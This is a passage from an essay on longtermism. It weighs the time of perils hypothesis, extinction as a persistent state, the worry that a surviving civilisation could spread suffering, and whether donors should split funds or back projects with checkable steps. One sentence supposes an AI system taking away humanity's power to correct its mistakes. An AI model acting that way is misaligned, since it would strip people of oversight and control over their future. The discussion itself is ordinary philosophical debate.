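Longtermists can reply that r will not stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, perhaps because well-behaved AI systems will help to prevent other disasters. If so, f / r could be very large. But the hypothesis is a forecast about the world after the transition. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* argues that destructive technology may stay cheaper than defences against it, and that the surveillance needed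 to keep everyone safe could become a permanent tyranny.

### Extinction as a narrow target

Defenders of work to prevent extinction can accept nearly everything critics say about the unpredictable future, because they don't claim to know what people will be doing in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill rely on persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. A planner who lowers the chance of extinction doesn't have to trace millions of small effects over centuries. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise note that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and decisions. That case is therefore compatible with near-total ignorance about the effects of most actions.

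The defence works best when a planner knows what would cause extinction and how to stop it, as with an asteroid on a collision course. AI is a harder case because the planner has to work out which actions lower the risk, and Karnofsky's examples of alignment research that backfires show how easily a plausible action could raise it.

Critics also question whether survival would be good on balance. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* cites Brian Tomasik's worry that a civilisation spreading through space might take wild-animal suffering with it, or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. MacAskill replies that people seldom want suffering for its own sake, so the future should move towards what they do want. But people put up with a lot of suffering they don't want, and cruel people sometimes gain power.

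A defender might answer that people can correct their mistakes only if they survive. This is a real advantage, but it is worth little if a tyranny or an AI system has taken away the survivors' power to correct anything. Someone who cares mainly about the eight billion people now alive can avoid most of this dispute, since nearly all of them want to stay alive.

### Splitting the money, or insisting on checkable steps

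*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* recommends funding well-supported ways to reduce existential risk, avoiding speculative ones, and keeping a substantial share for present problems. Greaves observes that many donors already hedge in a similar way, giving something in case it does a lot of good, but less than they would if they were more confident.

If the directors put half their money into bed nets, they could expect to save about 10,000 lives whatever happens with AI. A director who trusts the 51% figure would see this as a large loss, because moving half the money gives up 800,000 expected lives if benefits rise in proportion to spending. But a director whose reasonable estimates run from 45% to 55% has no single figure to trust and can reasonably value spending part of the budget on visible good. Splitting also makes sense if there are few excellent AI projects and they would soon be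 fully funded. It doesn't solve the feedback problem itself, because surveys of bed nets can't show whether the safety tests work.

Others would keep all the money in long-term work but fund only projects with intermediate steps that can be checked, such as the pandemic-detection team that rehearses with familiar viruses. If this raised the correlation between measurement and true value from 0.1 to 0.5, the programme that measured best out of ten would be worth 1.77 on average instead of 1.15. The correlation will rise that much only if success at these steps predicts the final outcome well.

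The rule also excludes some good projects. Preventing a war between nuclear powers might take years of quiet talks with no countable result, while a team that publishes a safety benchmark can report progress every month. A donor who insisted on checkable steps would always fund the benchmark, even when the talks mattered more. If the checkable projects are worth 0.3 on average instead of 1, the best of ten is worth 1.07, and the donor would do slightly better choosing from the full list with poor measurements.
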